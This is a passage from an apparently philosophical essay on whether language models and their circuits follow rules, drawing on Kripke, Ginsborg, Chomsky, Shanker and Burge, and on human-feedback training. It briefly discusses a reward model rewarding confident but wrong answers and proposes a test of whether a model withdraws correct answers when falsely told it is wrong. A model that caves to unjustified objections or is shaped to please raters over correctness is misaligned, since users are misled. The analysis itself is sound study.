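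Ginsborg compares the child with a parrot trained to say "green". Even if everything in its training was green, opaque and inedible, a typical parrot will still say "green" for a translucent green cup or a green apple, because it is naturally disposed to generalise by colour. She explains the child's "42" in the same way, by training and a natural way of going on from it, but the child, unlike the parrot, also takes the response to be appropriate.

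In her account, people mean addition by "plus" if they are disposed to give sums and, in doing so, to regard each answer as appropriate given their earlier ones. Someone who forgets to carry and answers 115 to 68 + 57 has made a mistake, because 115 isn't what they were disposed to regard as appropriate.

Ginsborg requires somebody who takes the answer to be appropriate, but not a community that enforces the rule. She grants that a child's cognitive system might contain a representation of "add 2", but denies that it could be the basis for the child's sense that 42 is appropriate after 40, because the child has no access to it. By the same reasoning, a circuit that embodies addition could explain a model's answers without showing that the model takes them to be appropriate. The model's protests wouldn't show this either, because it could have learned to protest from texts in which people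 do.

An unusual child might feel just as sure about 43. Ginsborg answers that we keep our intuition in favour of 42 even when we consider that someone could have a different one. This describes our confidence in 42 but doesn't explain why that confidence is justified. Miller (2019), in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity*, argues that Ginsborg's reply to the problem of finite dispositions is inadequate, and that she is wrong to deny that understanding a word guides a person's use of it.

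However, even people may follow some rules without being guided by them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Wright's argument about basic uses of language, such as calling something blue. If we did this by reasoning from a rule, we would first have to judge that the thing is blue, so we would need the concept before we had the word. Wright thinks Wittgenstein showed that language doesn't depend on such prior concepts, and infers that in basic cases nothing really guides us. If he is right, we can't deny that a network follows a rule just because it responds without consulting one.

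### Whole agents and their parts

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argue in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003) that many brain scientists commit a "mereological fallacy", the mistake of ascribing to a part what makes sense only of the whole. An aeroplane needs an engine to fly, but the engine doesn't fly. Similarly, people need brains to calculate, but their brains don't do the calculating. They build on Wittgenstein's remark that we say only of human beings, and of things that behave like them, that they see or are conscious.

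In *Wittgenstein's Remarks on the Foundations of AI* (1998), Stuart Shanker argues that people who follow a rule can use it as a standard, for example to justify a step or admit a mistake. Alan Turing had broken calculation down into steps so simple that a machine could carry them out. In Shanker's view, simplifying the steps doesn't make rule-following mechanical, so producing the same results isn't enough for a machine to count as following the rule.

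No circuit meets Shanker's condition. The five circles in the modular network, for example, cannot explain why they favour 13 or acknowledge an error. Kripke's solution doesn't extend to circuits either, because no community accepts them as members.

The point about parts and wholes doesn't rule out whole models, though. In *Machines of Meaning*, Nunes and Antunes (2024) quote the philosopher Margaret Boden's view that understanding English is a property of people, not brains. They conclude that a machine's understanding would depend on how the whole system is embedded in the world, not on whether its components understand anything. They also define a symbol as a pattern that expresses a social norm, which a machine would have to learn among other users of symbols.

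### Chomsky's reply

Linguists attribute rules to a part of the mind, and Kripke saw that his argument threatened their theories. Noam Chomsky replied in *Knowledge of Language* (1986) that attributing such rules is ordinary science. Linguists propose rules for what he calls the language faculty, combine them with assumptions about memory and attention, and test the predictions. The evidence always fits other theories too, as it does in every science.

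Chomsky also denied that we attribute rules only to people who agree with us. Young children often say "sleeped" where adults say "slept". We readily say that these children follow a different past-tense rule from ours, and that rule helps us predict that they will also say "runned".

"Sleeped" is correct by the rule that explains the child's speech but a mistake in standard English. Similarly, researchers who trace a circuit can find a rule that explains the network's answers, but they can't tell from it whether those answers are correct by the standards of public arithmetic.

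Chomsky can recognise some errors without appealing to a community. Most people can't understand "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" when they hear it, although English grammar permits it. With pencil and paper they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died. Linguists therefore attribute the difficulty to memory, not to the rules. Kripke could ask why the limit isn't part of the rules. Linguists can answer that the same limit affects other tasks, such as repeating lists of digits. This is a good reason to prefer their theory, though it won't persuade a sceptic who denies that the theory describes any fact.

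Much of the dispute with Bennett and Hacker is about what "follows" means. The claim that a circuit follows a rule is false if it means that the circuit can justify its steps. But it may mean only that one mechanism produces the answers across many cases. Chomsky defends this kind of claim, and "embodies" is a less misleading word for it than "follows".

### Human text and human feedback

A language model learns from written records of a practice, such as worked sums, marked homework and arguments about words. These records include corrections as well as correct uses. But nobody corrects the model while it learns to predict this text, including the wrong sums in it.

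Human feedback is closer to what a teacher does. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer they prefer. If it gives the two answers scores of r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

With scores of 2 and 0, the probability is about 0.88. Engineers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

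The raters belong to a practice of correction, but they judge only a finite number of answers, and the reward model may extend their judgments to new answers in ways the raters wouldn't accept. If the raters prefer a confident explanation with a wrong total, the scores will reward a mistake. It counts as a mistake because the raters wanted correct sums, a standard that comes from their practice rather than from the scores.

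It is disputed whether being shaped by correction counts as taking part in the practice. A hedge doesn't take part in gardening when a gardener prunes it to a standard. A pupil can ask why an answer was wrong, dispute the correction and correct someone else, whereas a change to a model's weights gives the model nothing to consider or dispute. Yet very young children also change in response to corrections they can't discuss, and we regard them as beginning to enter the practice. The reader who objected to Hackett thought that people learn norms by something like reinforcement learning. If so, the training method can't be what excludes the model.

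During a conversation, a model can respond to correction more as the pupil does. When a user writes "You forgot to carry", it can recalculate, apologise or object. But its weights don't ordinarily change, so the correction doesn't affect later conversations unless the developer has given the model some kind of memory. A child can discuss a correction and learn from it in the same exchange, while a language model usually does the two separately.

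To test whether a model responds to corrections as corrections, researchers could give it sums and tell it that it is wrong after right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose it withdraws 90% of its wrong answers. If it also withdraws 90% of its right ones, it is reacting to the objection regardless of whether the answer was right. If it withdraws only 10% of its right ones, it distinguishes justified objections from unjustified ones to some extent. Researchers could then check whether it applies a justified correction to other sums, and whether it corrects a user who makes the same mistake.

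A model that did all this would be keeping score in something like Brandom's sense. Whether it also counts as a participant in the practice would depend partly on whether people hold it to what it says. Communal accounts therefore have the strange consequence that a model could begin to follow rules when people's treatment of it changed, even if its weights stayed the same.

### Which claim does each argument reach?

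Reiland's *Rule-Following II* describes rule-following as acting in cases where something general seems both to guide us and to constrain us. Circuit research can provide evidence about guidance, for example by showing whether a written instruction affects the model's answer, but it can't show that the rule constrains the model in the sense that the model is answerable to it. The arguments from practice, from the ability to justify (Shanker) and from attitude (Ginsborg) all concern constraint, so they bear most directly on the claim that the model follows the rule.

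Arguments about rule-following have little bearing on the claim that "a circuit represents the rule" if it means that the circuit embodies a procedure. They become relevant when researchers call some of the circuit's outputs mistakes, because a mistake requires a standard. A practice of correction could provide that standard, but a history of training might also do so.

The claim that a model's words mean what ours do can be weak or strong. The weak claim is that "95" on a screen means 95 to the people who read it, as it would in a printed table. The stronger claim is that the model itself means 95, and here the communal arguments matter most. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined a patient who tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the patient is wrong, but he accepts the doctor's correction and doesn't reply that he was using the word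 in his own sense. Burge concludes that the patient meant arthritis all along. A model that accepted justified corrections in the same way would have some claim to share our meanings, even where it used a word differently. Finding a circuit that implements addition wouldn't establish that the model shares our meanings, because the same circuit could combine tokens that nobody had used as numbers.
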